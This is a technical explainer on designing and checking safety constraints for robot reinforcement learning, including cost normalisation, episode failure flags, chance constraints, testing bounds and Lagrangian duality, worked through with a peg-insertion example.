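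Real systems also mix units. To discourage jerky motion, Kim and colleagues limit the average of three speeds that the operator has not commanded: the body's vertical speed, in metres per second, and two tilting speeds, in radians per second. One metre per second of bouncing therefore counts as much as one radian per second of rolling. This can work well when the numbers happen to be of similar size, as it evidently did for their robots. But the choice of units sets the relative weights without anyone having to justify them.

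Dividing by the threshold, as in the example, is the simplest normalisation. It works for forces, because zero force has a physical meaning, but less well for joint angles, because an engineer can put the zero anywhere. If moving the zero changes a joint's limit from 2 radians to 1 radian, the same physical overshoot of 0.1 radians changes from 5% of the limit to 10%. Half the joint's permitted range is a better scale, since it doesn't depend on where the zero is.

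Even then, equal relative excesses need not be equally bad. If the mechanical stop is 0.10 radians beyond the joint's limit, the joint has reached the stop at step 6, yet its relative excess is 0.05, a quarter of the relative excess in force at that step. The designer can avoid this with a scale based on harm, setting sᵢ to the excess at which real damage begins, so that a normalised margin of 1 means damage for every failure. For the joint, that scale is 0.10 radians, and its normalised margin at step 6 rises from 0.05 to 1. The scale also serves as a severity weight, because a smaller sᵢ makes an excess count for more. Setting it requires knowing where damage begins, which designers often have to estimate or find by testing parts until they break.

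Another option is to let the training data determine the scale. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trains a four-legged robot with a method that shrinks future rewards after a violation. The paper discusses the union for this purpose but uses the largest scaled violation. Each scale is a running average of the largest violation in recent batches of training data. An excess of 5 N counts as 0.25 when the largest excess is 20 N, and as 1 once the largest excess has fallen to 5 N. This keeps the signal useful as the robot improves, but it would be a poor basis for a fixed limit in a CMDP, because the same limit would permit less and less force as training went on.

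The largest margin and the union can rank the safety of two policies differently. If one policy exceeds the force limit by 1% at four time steps and another exceeds it by 50% at one, the union totals are 4 and 1, and the margin totals are 0.04 and 0.5. The second policy is therefore safer by the union, and the first is safer by the largest margin. The union's ranking may be better when the limit protects a motor that wears a little with every excess, but the margin's ranking is better when it protects a peg that snaps under high force.

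Like the union, the largest margin counts only the worst failure at each moment. This makes little difference in the example, where the totals of 0.82 and 0.87 differ by the joint's relative excess of 0.05 at step 6. But with a dozen simultaneous violations of similar size, the sum could be 12 times the maximum.

### A smooth version of the maximum

The maximum has a sharp corner wherever two margins are equal, and away from such corners it responds only to the larger one. Some training methods work better with a smooth function. The usual choice is

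S = (1/β) log(exp(βm₁) + exp(βm₂) + … + exp(βmₙ)),

where the margins are already normalised, log is the natural logarithm and β is a positive number that the designer chooses. The larger β is, the closer S comes to the true maximum.

The size of the error follows in two steps. Let M be the largest margin. The sum inside the logarithm contains the term exp(βM), and none of its n terms is bigger than that, so the sum lies between exp(βM) and n exp(βM). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

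M ≤ S ≤ M + log(n)/β.

S is therefore never below the true maximum. If S is zero or negative, every margin is too, so the approximation never classifies an unsafe state as safe. However, it can classify a safe state as unsafe. With 12 joints and β = 50, the error can reach log(12)/50, or about 0.05. If all 12 joints are at a margin of −0.03, safely inside their limits, S is about +0.02 and marks the state as unsafe. Whether this extra caution is acceptable depends on how close to its limits the robot has to work.

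Reducing the error for 12 joints to 0.01 takes a β of about 250. With a β that large, a margin of 0.5 produces an exponential too large to store in single precision. Software avoids this problem by subtracting the largest margin from every margin before computing the exponentials, then adding it back at the end.

A designer must apply the formula before setting negative values to zero. Setting negative margins to zero first produces a cost even when nothing is wrong. With β = 20 and two margins both set to zero, S = log(2)/20, or about 0.035. Over the six safe steps of the ten-step example, this adds up to 0.21, a quarter of the total for the real violations.

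Many constrained learning algorithms can use the plain maximum, because they only record the cost at each time step and never differentiate the function that produced it. The smooth version helps when the training method passes gradients through a model of the robot, as the method of Ma and colleagues does with a learned neural network. With the plain maximum, the gradient at step 6 would act only to reduce the force. With β = 5, the smooth version assigns 68% of the gradient to the force and 32% to the joint, but S is 0.28 where the true maximum is 0.20. With β = 20, S is 0.202, but the joint's share falls to 5%. When choosing β, the designer has to trade the accuracy of S against the share of the gradient that goes to lesser failures.

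### "And", "unless" and "for longer than"

The rules so far treat each failure as bad in itself, but some conditions are unsafe only in combination. A fast arm movement may be harmless in an empty cell and dangerous when a person is within reach. Multiplying the two indicators, u_fast × u_near, gives an indicator that is 1 only when both conditions hold. With margins, taking the smaller of the two works the same way, because it is positive only when both are positive. The combined indicator can be used in a union or a sum like any other.

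A rule containing "unless" needs an indicator for the exception. If a force above 5 N is a failure unless the peg has already entered the hole, the combined indicator is u_force × (1 − e), where e is 1 when the peg is in the hole. Chane-Sane and colleagues use such an exception. They limit the robot's body tilt and hip angles so that it walks in a natural style, but switch these limits off on rough ground, where climbing may require an awkward posture. The software classifies the ground as flat when its measured height varies little around the robot. The policy also receives these height measurements, so it has the information to tell whether the limits apply.

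An exception can also create an incentive to exploit it. If a policy is allowed to press harder once the peg is in the hole, it may learn to get the tip of the peg barely over the edge and then push. The definition of e therefore needs as much care as the force threshold. For example, requiring the peg to be two millimetres deep would remove most of this incentive.

Conditions on duration cause a different difficulty, because a CMDP requires the cost to be a function of the current state and action. Suppose a force above 10 N does harm only if it lasts for at least three consecutive time steps. Whether 12 N is unsafe then depends on the two previous steps, and the current force doesn't contain that information.

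The solution is to add memory to the state in the form of a counter k, which increases by 1 at every time step with excess force and returns to 0 otherwise. The duration indicator is 1 when k reaches 3. In the ten-step example, k is 1, 2 and 3 at steps 4, 5 and 6, so only step 6 is unsafe and the total for force drops from 3 to 1. The policy should observe k too, because it can push briefly at k = 0 but has to let go at k = 2, and it may be unable to tell these situations apart without the counter.

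A policy can evade a simple counter that resets when the force drops. If it repeatedly presses for two steps and lets go for one, it never triggers the indicator, although the force is above 10 N two thirds of the time. If the harm accumulates, as heat does in a motor, a slowly decaying running average tracks it better than the counter does.

Some constraints on legged robots depend on timing. Chane-Sane and colleagues constrain how long each foot stays in the air, which requires a record of when it left the ground. Kim and colleagues use internal clocks to define when each foot should be on the ground. They include the clock readings in the policy's observations because the same foot contact can be correct or a failure, depending on the point in the cycle. Each such condition adds only a number or two to the state, but without them the cost looks random to the learner.

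### One flag for a whole episode

Taking the union over time as well as over failures gives an *episode flag*, which is 1 if any failure occurs at any time step. As a per-step cost, it is 1 at the first unsafe time step and 0 at all others. This too requires memory: one bit that records whether a failure has already happened. The flag's expected value is the probability of any failure in an episode (the *failure probability*). The one-time cost that Geibel and Wysotzki attach to error states also has a probability as its expected value.

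The flag is easy to explain, and researchers often use it to evaluate finished policies. *Don't Run with Scissors* (Jabbour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study vision-language-action models, large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. These models are often too big for the computers that robots carry. One way to shrink them is *pruning*, which sets a large share of the network's weights to zero. Language models usually lose little accuracy when pruned, and Jabbour and colleagues wanted to know whether the same was true of models that control robots.

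For tasks with a robot arm, they count an episode as unsafe if it violates one or more of five conditions:

| Condition | Violation |
|---|---|
| Joint limits | A joint comes within 0.1% of its limit |
| Arm collision | Any part of the arm other than the hand makes unintended contact |
| Object motion | An object moves faster than 1.0 metre per second |
| Hand position | More than 5% of the hand is outside its permitted region |
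| Body position | More than 1% of the robot is outside its permitted region |

For tasks in which a legged robot walks through a building, they count only collisions.

Pruning half the weights of the OpenVLA model cut its success rate on one group of simulated arm tasks from 85.2% to zero and raised its share of unsafe episodes from 33.4% to 46.4% or 51.6%, depending on the pruning method. The success rate of NaVILA, a navigation model, fell from 43.0% to zero, while its share of unsafe episodes rose from 23.0% to 46.0% with one method and to 100% with the other. Jabbour and colleagues then added a compact correction to each pruned layer, computed from the difference between the original and pruned weights. Across four groups of arm tasks, pruning raised the share of unsafe episodes by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the correction and 1.5 points with it.

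In another test, a humanoid robot had to put an apple in a bin, with ten attempts per model. The pruned model never succeeded and was unsafe in nine attempts. The robot hit itself, hit the table or moved its hand beyond the table's edges, and sometimes did several of these in one attempt. The flag is 1 whether one or several of these happen.

Even without pruning, OpenVLA succeeded in 85.2% of episodes and was unsafe in 33.4%, so at least 18.6% of episodes were both successful and unsafe. The success rate alone would not show that those episodes were unsafe.

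It is harder to say how dangerous the flagged states were, because the five conditions differ in strictness. A joint within 0.1% of its limit is practically at its stop. But the permitted regions come from the dataset of correct demonstrations, so a hand outside them may be in an unusual place without being about to hit anything. Because meeting any one condition is enough to flag a state, the condition that triggers most easily can dominate the total. A rise from 33.4% to 51.6% could therefore mean more collisions or just more movement outside the permitted regions. Reporting the five rates alongside the combined one would show which conditions caused the rise.

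The share of episodes flagged unsafe also depends on how long the episodes are. NaVILA's robot walked an average of 11.7 metres per episode before pruning and 17.6 metres after pruning with the method that left 46.0% of episodes unsafe, so it had about 50% more distance in which to hit something. If every time step carries the same independent 0.1% risk of failure, 18% of 200-step episodes and 33% of 400-step episodes are unsafe. A failure rate per time step or per metre would distinguish a clumsier robot from one whose episodes were merely longer.

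## What a limit on expected unsafe visitation guarantees

Episode flags show how many episodes become unsafe, whereas a CMDP usually limits the average amount of unsafe time. That average can be low even when most episodes are briefly unsafe, and it can be high because of a few episodes with long unsafe periods.

### Converting a rate into a discounted sum

Designers often state a limit as a share of time steps, such as D = 0.025, the figure Kim and colleagues use for several of their costs. Many training algorithms need a limit on a discounted sum. An expected discounted cost is the average cost under the occupancy measure, divided by 1 − γ. When U is binary, that average is the unsafe rate, written ρ, so

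E[U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + …] = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Uₜ = 1) = ρ / (1 − γ),

and a rate limit D becomes d = D / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a limit of D = 0.025 becomes d = 2.5.

The rate ρ differs slightly from the share of unsafe steps counted in a recording, partly because it includes the resting state after the episode ends. In the peg task, the weights of the 150 time steps add up to only 0.78, so d = 2.5 allows the robot to be unsafe for 3.2% of the weighted time before the episode ends.

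The shrinking weights matter far more in long episodes. At γ = 0.99, step 300 has a weight of about 0.05. Under a limit of 2.5, a robot that is safe for the first 370 steps of a 1,000-step episode and unsafe for the remaining 630 meets the constraint, because its discounted cost is 2.4. A robot that is unsafe only in the first three steps has a cost of 2.97 and violates it.

A discount factor closer to 1 reduces this distortion. At γ = 0.999, step 300 still has a weight of 0.74. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) avoids the problem by adding up costs without discounting, which works when episodes have a maximum length T. The conversion is then d = D × T.

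### What the average hides

Even without discounting, policies with the same average unsafe rate can behave very differently. Over episodes of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 is an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A *steady* policy might have that rate because every episode contains exactly 25 unsafe steps, scattered at random. An *erratic* policy might have the same rate because 39 out of 40 episodes contain no unsafe steps and all 1,000 steps of the other are unsafe.

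Training can produce this kind of unevenness even when the robot's movements involve no randomness. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) simulated balancing a double pendulum, with safety and success at the task in conflict. Two standard CMDP algorithms learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but some episodes looked like those of a policy trained with no safety constraint. Meeting the limit on average therefore gives no assurance to an operator who always starts the machine from a position where the policy favours the task.

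### Unsafe rate and failure probability

Let N be the number of unsafe time steps in an episode. The failure probability is Pr(N ≥ 1), and the expected undiscounted count is E[N]. If an episode contains no unsafe step, its flag and its count are both 0. Otherwise the flag is 1 and the count is at least 1. The flag is therefore never larger than the count, and averaging over episodes gives

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

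A limit of d = 0.01 on the undiscounted count guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a failure. A limit of d = 3 does not constrain the failure probability, which cannot exceed 1 anyway.

The converse fails. The erratic policy has a failure probability of only 2.5%, but its expected count is 25. The exact relation is

E[N] = Pr(N ≥ 1) × E[N | N ≥ 1],

where the last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have any. For the steady policy, this gives 25 = 1 × 25, and for the erratic one, 25 = 0.025 × 1,000. The relation also shows how cautious the bound can be. If a failure typically lasts 20 time steps, a limit of d = 0.01 allows failures in only 0.05% of episodes, twenty times fewer than the 1% that the designer wanted.

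With discounting, the expected cost is no longer an upper bound on the probability of failure. A policy that fails once per episode, always at step 300, has a discounted cost of 0.05 and a failure probability of 1. Dividing the discounted cost by the smallest weight in the episode, γᵀ⁻¹, restores a valid bound. This multiplies the cost by about 4.5 for the peg's 150 steps, which is tolerable, but by about 23,000 for 1,000 steps, which makes the bound useless.

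The failure probability and the expected count are equal when no episode can have more than one unsafe step. This happens if the episode ends at its first failure, as it does when the peg breaks in the simulations of Brown and colleagues. (Ending episodes early also takes away the rewards that would have followed, and some training methods rely on this.)

Chow and colleagues get the same equality without ending the episode, by using the episode flag as the cost. They multiply the cost by a memory bit that drops from 1 to 0 after the first unsafe step, so the software has to compute the cost before updating the bit. One formula in their appendix reverses this order, which would make the cost always zero, but their full transition rule is correct.

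Limits on the probability of ever reaching a hazardous region are common in motion planning, while limits on the expected number of visits suit maintenance problems, in which a machine can tolerate a certain number of them.

### Five requirements, two policies

Wachi and colleagues sort the constraints in the safe-learning literature into seven formulations. Some of these differ only in whether the cost is binary or whether the threshold changes over time. For a binary U and fixed thresholds, five distinct requirements remain. The steady and erratic policies show how they differ:

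| Requirement | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | E[N] ≤ 25 | Met | Met |
| Probability at each step | Pr(Uₜ = 1) ≤ 0.025 for every t | Met | Met |
| Probability of any failure | Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ 0.05 | Violated | Met |
| Budget for every episode | Pr(N ≤ 25) = 1 | Met | Violated |
| No failures | Pr(N = 0) = 1 | Violated | Violated |

A limit on the probability of being in an unsafe state at each step would stop a robot from delaying its unsafe time until late in the episode, where discounting gives it less weight. But it doesn't rule out the erratic policy, because only one episode in 40 is unsafe at any given step.

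Which policy is safer depends on how unsafe steps cause damage. If U marks time steps of high motor torque and every such step wears the motor a little, the two policies wear it out equally fast, and the average total is the right thing to limit. If a single unsafe step breaks the peg, the steady policy breaks a peg in every episode, while the erratic policy breaks one in every 40 episodes. If brief overloads are harmless but a long one burns out the motor, the steady policy is safer.

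Wachi and colleagues find that requirements that must hold with probability 1 usually give more safety and less reward. Their catalogue lists more than 20 algorithms for limits on the average total but only four for limits on the probability of any failure. The difference is partly due to convenience, because an average cost has the same mathematical form as an average reward, so existing methods can be reused.

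### When one failure is too many

The main objection to CMDPs in robotics is that a limit on an average is the wrong requirement for irreversible damage. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A robot that breaks the glass could still meet a limit on the average if it handles glasses carefully for the rest of the month. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a cost budget is inadequate for hard requirements such as avoiding collisions.

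Part of this objection concerns the choice of cost, not averaging. With the episode flag as the cost, d = 0.001 means the robot breaks a glass in at most one attempt in 1,000. Costs are never negative, so the robot can meet a limit of d = 0 only by staying safe with probability 1.

With a limit of d = 0, the robot may stop doing its job. Ganai and colleagues trained a standard CMDP algorithm with this limit and got few violations but almost no reward.

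A *chance constraint* allows a small failure probability δ:

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ δ.

Wachi and colleagues call this form quite challenging to solve directly. Most of the work they review makes further assumptions or approximates it, for example by limiting the expected count to δ, which is safe but can be far too strict. The memory bit of Chow and colleagues avoids that extra strictness, but with it only the first failure in an episode counts, so a robot that has bumped the table once has no reason to avoid bumping it again. A second constraint that limits the count of all unsafe steps would restore the incentive.

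### A budget for every episode

Sootla and colleagues require the total cost to stay within the budget d in every episode, apart from a set of episodes with probability zero:

Pr(U₀ + U₁ + … ≤ d) = 1.

Their method adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and without discounting each time step simply subtracts that step's cost:

z₀ = d, zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − Uₜ.

While z is zero or more, the robot receives its normal reward. Once z is negative, a large fixed penalty replaces the reward at every step. With d = 3, the peg robot can be unsafe for three time steps, and the fourth triggers the penalty. An episode with 30 unsafe steps is therefore penalized even if nine episodes with none bring the average down to three.

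The policy observes z, so it can take a small risk early and act more cautiously when little budget remains. When Sootla and colleagues removed z from the observations in the double-pendulum task, the policy left much of its budget unused and performed worse. Observing z also allows an operator to choose a budget for each episode without retraining. Sootla and colleagues made this possible by training one set of policies with random budgets between 5 and 100.

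In theory, the guarantee holds only if the penalty is infinite. In practice, the penalty is finite and has to be chosen carefully. Sootla and colleagues used 200 for the double pendulum. Penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more violations than moderate ones, which they attribute to numerical problems in training. All their test episodes stayed within the budget on simpler tasks, but a few exceeded it on a navigation task from Safety Gym.

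The method also adds one number to the state for each constraint, and it reduces reward when the requirement is stricter than the task needs. It doesn't prevent violations during training, and sometimes no policy can meet the requirement. If a random jolt can always push the contact force above 10 N, the robot can be safe with probability 1 only by staying away from the hole.

A limit of three unsafe steps doesn't protect a peg that breaks on the first one. If the damage is irreversible, the limit has to be zero.

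### Limiting the worst moment

The method of Zhao and colleagues limits the largest cost in an episode, averaged over episodes:

E[max(c₀, c₁, c₂, …)] ≤ w.

A CMDP needs a sum, so they turn the maximum into one. The state includes M, the largest cost so far, and each time step contributes only the amount by which it exceeds M:

Dₜ = max(cₜ − Mₜ, 0).

In the ten-step example from the previous section, the force exceeded its limit by 1, 5 and 2 N at steps 4, 5 and 6. The running maximum increases by 1, 4 and 0 N at these steps, and these increments add up to the maximum of 5 N. For a binary U, the increments add up to the episode flag, so the method limits the failure probability.

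This requirement still limits only an average. With w = 1 N, a policy may exceed the force limit by 100 N in one episode out of 100 if it never exceeds it in the others. However, because the excess is never negative, the probability that its peak is at least m is at most w/m, so excesses of 20 N or more can occur in at most 5% of episodes.

The robot also has no incentive to recover quickly. Once the excess reaches 5 N, it can stay there for the rest of the episode without adding to the cost. That may be acceptable for a brittle peg, but not for a motor that is heating up.

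### Predicting failure from the current state

A reachability value describes what lies ahead of a state under a given policy. An earlier method, Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning, uses the worst cost still to come:

V(s) = max(h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …), starting from s₀ = s,

where h is zero in safe states and grows with the size of the violation. If V is zero, the robot will stay safe from that state onward. The method aims for this in every starting state where it is possible.

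Ganai and colleagues argue that this value gives training too little information. If the worst excess ahead is 5 N, removing ten excesses of 4 N that come before it leaves V unchanged. The definition also assumes that each state has only one possible future, which is rarely true when a robot touches a real object.

Their own method, RESPO, instead estimates the probability φ of any future violation. For a binary U,

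φ(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise the average of φ(s′) over possible next states s′.

Suppose the peg rests on the rim of the hole, and the policy's next command has a 20% chance of breaking the peg. If the peg survives, its remaining failure probability is 5%. The total failure probability is then φ = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. RESPO uses this probability, calculated for the safest policy, to decide what to optimize in each state. Where safety is achievable, it maximizes reward while trying to keep the cost at zero. Where even the safest policy will probably fail, it focuses on reducing the time spent in unsafe states and returning to safety.

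To make learning converge, the algorithm multiplies the next state's estimate by a discount factor at every step, so the learned φ is lower than the true probability. With a factor of 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen 300 steps ahead appears as a 5% risk. The theory guarantees only that, under certain assumptions, training converges to a policy that is locally optimal for RESPO's objective.

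In simulations by Ganai and colleagues, RESPO usually earned the highest reward among the safety methods and had few violations. On a button-pressing task, the earlier reachability method earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. But when Ma and colleagues tested RESPO on simulated drones, it learned a safe but useless policy of staying nearly in place.

The method of Ma and colleagues gives a numerical lower bound on the probability that the robot stays safe for K time steps. They first train a neural network to predict the robot's movements. They then compare its predictions with 1,000 recorded trajectories and choose an error margin wide enough to contain whole new trajectories 90% of the time. This step is called *conformal prediction*. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but the new trajectories must come from the same conditions as the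 recorded ones. Finally, they predict the movement from 2,000 new starting states and check whether the prediction, widened by the error margin, ever touches an unsafe state. If a share v of these predictions stays clear, the bound is

Pr(safe for K steps) ≥ (v − √(log(2/δ) / 2n)) (1 − α)(1 − δ),

where n is the number of starting states, α the chance that a trajectory leaves its error margin, and δ an allowance for an unlucky sample of starting states.

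With the values Ma and colleagues use (n = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), the bound can't exceed 83%, even if every prediction stays clear. It also weakens as K grows, because prediction errors accumulate. When balancing a pole on a cart, the method verified a high probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the competing policies had a useful bound beyond 20 steps. A bound of 83% is too weak to justify releasing a robot near people. The method is more useful for training, because it can adjust the policy to reduce the worst predicted margin. The method also assumes that the robot observes its state perfectly, which Ma and colleagues call the most important open problem.

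### Checking a limit by testing

Whatever constraint a designer chooses, the finished policy needs a test, and the simplest one is to run it n times and count the failures. Suppose there are none. If the true failure probability is p and the episodes are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

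(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the failure probability is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If it were higher, n trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from −log(0.05), which is 2.996.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on failure probability | Time at 10 seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|
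| 10 | 26% | under 2 minutes |
| 100 | 3% | 17 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | over 8 hours |

The times don't include resetting the robot between attempts, which can take longer than the attempts. One failure in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

Sootla and colleagues evaluated each policy on 100 episodes. Where no episode exceeded the budget, they describe the policies as safe with probability 1. For any single policy, the test alone supports only the claim that at most about 3% of episodes exceed the budget. By the same arithmetic, finding no failures in the 1,000 trajectories that Ma and colleagues used for calibration would limit the failure probability to 0.3%, a much stronger result than their bound can give.

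Checking that a policy meets a limit on unsafe time can take more testing than expected. An episode of T steps has at most T unsafe steps, so the expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is at most T times the probability of failure. For the peg task, 100 clean episodes only show that E[N] is below about 4.4, which is not enough to show that the policy meets a limit of d = 3. That takes 149 clean episodes, or fewer if the designer knows that failures are short.

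Unsafe steps tend to come in runs, so the 15,000 time steps in those 100 episodes should not be treated as independent trials. For example, the erratic policy has an 8% chance of showing no unsafe steps in a 100-episode test, even though its true average is 25 per episode. It is safer to count the unsafe steps in each episode and judge the uncertainty from how much these totals vary.

Repeated testing weakens the result too. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each with a true failure probability of 3%, and tests each one on 100 episodes. The chance that at least one policy finishes without a failure is 62%. If the team then releases that policy and reports a bound of 3/n, the bound rests on a clean run that was mostly luck. Testing the chosen policy again on new episodes fixes this, provided the team doesn't keep repeating the process until a policy passes.

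The test conditions also have to match those of actual use. Simulated episodes without a failure bound the failure probability only in the simulator, and tests that all start with the peg well aligned show little about how often the robot fails when the peg starts badly aligned.

A test also does not cover failures that the indicator misses. If the software reads the force once per command and catches only 4% of short impacts, 300 episodes with no detected impact limit the probability of a *detected* impact to 1%. With at most one impact per episode, the probability of any impact could be as high as 25%.

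## How the limit changes the best policy

A test shows whether a trained policy stays within its limit. The limit also determines which policy training ought to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the peg robot has two ways to insert the peg. A fast insertion earns 10 points but has an average of eight unsafe time steps, and a slow one earns 6 points with none. Without a limit, the robot should always insert fast. With a limit of d = 2, it should use the fast insertion in 25% of episodes and the slow one in the other 75%. It then averages exactly two unsafe steps and earns

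0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 points.

More fast insertions would break the limit, and fewer would earn less.

### The best policy as a linear programme

This calculation is a *linear programme*, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the only unknown is f, the share of fast insertions. We maximise 10f + 6(1 − f) while keeping 8f ≤ 2 and f between 0 and 1.

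Every CMDP with finitely many states and actions has the same form, provided the unknowns are the entries of the occupancy measure x and not the policy's probabilities:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ)

subject to

Σ x(s, a) U(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s,

x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a.

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s, and the sum containing P runs over every state s′ and action a′ that could have led to s. The line with d is the safety limit. The line with μ requires the time spent in a state to match how often the robot starts there or arrives from elsewhere. Without this constraint, the best solution would have the peg in the hole all the time, even though the robot never moved it there.

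Dividing each entry of x by the total for its state gives the policy. Suppose the robot spends 3% of its discounted time with the peg resting on the rim, 1% pushing hard and 2% pushing gently. It then pushes hard in that state with probability 1/3. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, proves that this conversion loses nothing on average, because for any policy, even one that remembers the whole episode, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy measure. The two policies can still differ in how evenly they spread unsafe steps across episodes, because x records only averages.

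Solving this programme by listing every state is infeasible for a real arm. Seven joints, with only ten positions and ten speeds each, give 10¹⁴ states. But the linear form still shows properties of the best policy that matter for large problems.

Under a constraint, the best action can depend on where other episodes start. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a single policy can be best from every starting state at once. The blog post gives a two-state example in which a constraint makes this impossible, and the peg behaves similarly. Suppose the fast insertion is unsafe, for eight time steps, only when the peg starts misaligned. If a quarter of episodes start that way, the robot can always insert fast, because the average is exactly the limit of two unsafe steps per episode. If half of them do, it can insert fast in only half of the misaligned episodes. A new parts feeder that misaligns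 more pegs can therefore change what the robot should do with each misaligned peg, even though the physics of a misaligned start is the same.

### The price of an unsafe step

The *Lagrangian* replaces the limit with a price λ, which is zero or more, on each unit of cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

Since C(π) is the expected sum of U, this equals the expected sum of r − λU, plus λd, which does not depend on the policy. For a fixed λ, the best policy therefore maximises the expected sum of r − λU, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The multiplier λ weights U just as the fixed penalty w did, but its value now follows from the limit.

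For the peg, the fast insertion scores 10 − 8λ and the slow one always scores 6. Adding the constant 2λ to the better of the two gives the *dual function* g(λ), the largest value of the Lagrangian at that price:

| λ | Score of fast insertion | Score of slow insertion | g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 6 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Every value in the last column is an upper bound on the reward the robot can earn within its limit. A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. In turn, g(λ) is at least as large as that Lagrangian. The lowest bound is 7, at λ = 0.5. The robot that inserts fast 25% of the time earns exactly 7, so no policy within the limit can do better.

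When the lowest bound equals the best feasible reward, the problem has *zero duality gap*. This is surprising for a CMDP because concavity usually guarantees a zero gap, and the return is not a concave function of the policy's action probabilities. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* derives the result from the linear programme. Let P(d) be the best reward at limit d. Mixing the occupancy measures of the best policies for limits of 1 and 3 in equal parts gives a cost of at most 2 and the average of the two rewards, so P(2) is at least (P(1) + P(3)) / 2. The same argument works for any two limits and any proportions. P is therefore concave, so a straight line can touch its graph from above at the chosen limit, and the slope of that line is the best λ. The proof is for discounted sums. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, finds no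 gap for undiscounted totals either, under suitable conditions.

For the peg, the graph rises in a straight line from 6 points at d = 0 to 10 points at d = 8, then stays flat. Its slope at d = 2 is 0.5, so tightening the limit from two unsafe steps to one lowers the reward by half a point. In general, for small changes in the limit, λ is the reward lost per unit of tightening or gained per unit of loosening. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls λ a *shadow price*, the economists' term for the value of one more unit of a limited resource, such as a kilowatt of power. *CLAUSE* (2025), on software that reasons over knowledge graphs, states the same relation for a CMDP with limits on tokens and interaction steps.

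A value of λ means little without its units. If the designer states the limit as a share of the peg's 150 time steps, the same λ becomes 0.75 points per percentage point. If someone doubles all the rewards, λ doubles to 1 and the best policy stays the same. With a fixed penalty, doubling the rewards could change the best policy.

Raising the price never makes the best policy less safe on average. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, prove this for long-run averages, and the main step is short. Suppose policy 1 is best at price λ₁ and policy 2 is best at a higher price λ₂, with rewards J₁ and J₂ and costs C₁ and C₂. Then

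J₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ J₂ − λ₁C₂ and J₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ J₁ − λ₂C₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ cannot be larger than C₁.

### Slack, binding and infeasible limits

A limit is *slack* when the robot would stay below it even if it ignored safety. With d = 10, the peg robot can always insert fast, because that uses only 8 of the 10 allowed. The limit's Lagrange multiplier is zero, and moving the limit to 9 or 11 does not change the best policy.

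A *binding* limit costs reward. For the peg, every limit from 0 to just under 8 is binding. The price is then positive, and the best policy uses its whole allowance. One equation covers both cases:

λ (d − C(π)) = 0.

Either the optimal multiplier λ is zero or the best policy π reaches the limit exactly, so that C(π) = d. This follows from the zero duality gap, which makes g(λ) equal to the policy's reward J(π). Since g(λ) is also at least J(π) + λ(d − C(π)), the term λ(d − C(π)) cannot be positive. Because π is feasible, the term cannot be negative either, so it must be zero.

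A limit is *infeasible* when no policy can meet it. Suppose random jolts push the force above 10 N for an average of half a time step per episode, however gently the robot inserts. The slow insertion then scores 6 − 0.5λ, and with a limit of 0.3 the dual function is 6 − 0.2λ for large λ. This keeps falling as λ grows, so no finite λ minimizes it. An algorithm that raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit would never stop raising it.

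The proof of zero duality gap assumes *Slater's condition*, that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. Such a policy also caps the price. If it earns J₀ at cost C₀, then P(d) = g(λ) ≥ J₀ + λ(d − C₀), and so

λ ≤ (P(d) − J₀) / (d − C₀).

For the peg, the slow insertion gives λ ≤ (7 − 6) / (2 − 0) = 0.5, which happens to be the exact value of λ.

A limit of d = 0 never meets Slater's condition, because no policy can average fewer than zero unsafe steps, and a finite multiplier λ that enforces the limit may then not exist. Suppose the robot can choose any average number c of unsafe steps per episode from 0 to 8, and the best reward at that number is 6 + √(2c), which rises from 6 to 10. If each unsafe step is penalized by λ, the robot does best with c = 1/(2λ²). Even at λ = 10, that leaves an average of one unsafe step in every 200 episodes. No finite λ brings c to zero, because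 the reward gained per unsafe step grows without bound as c approaches zero.

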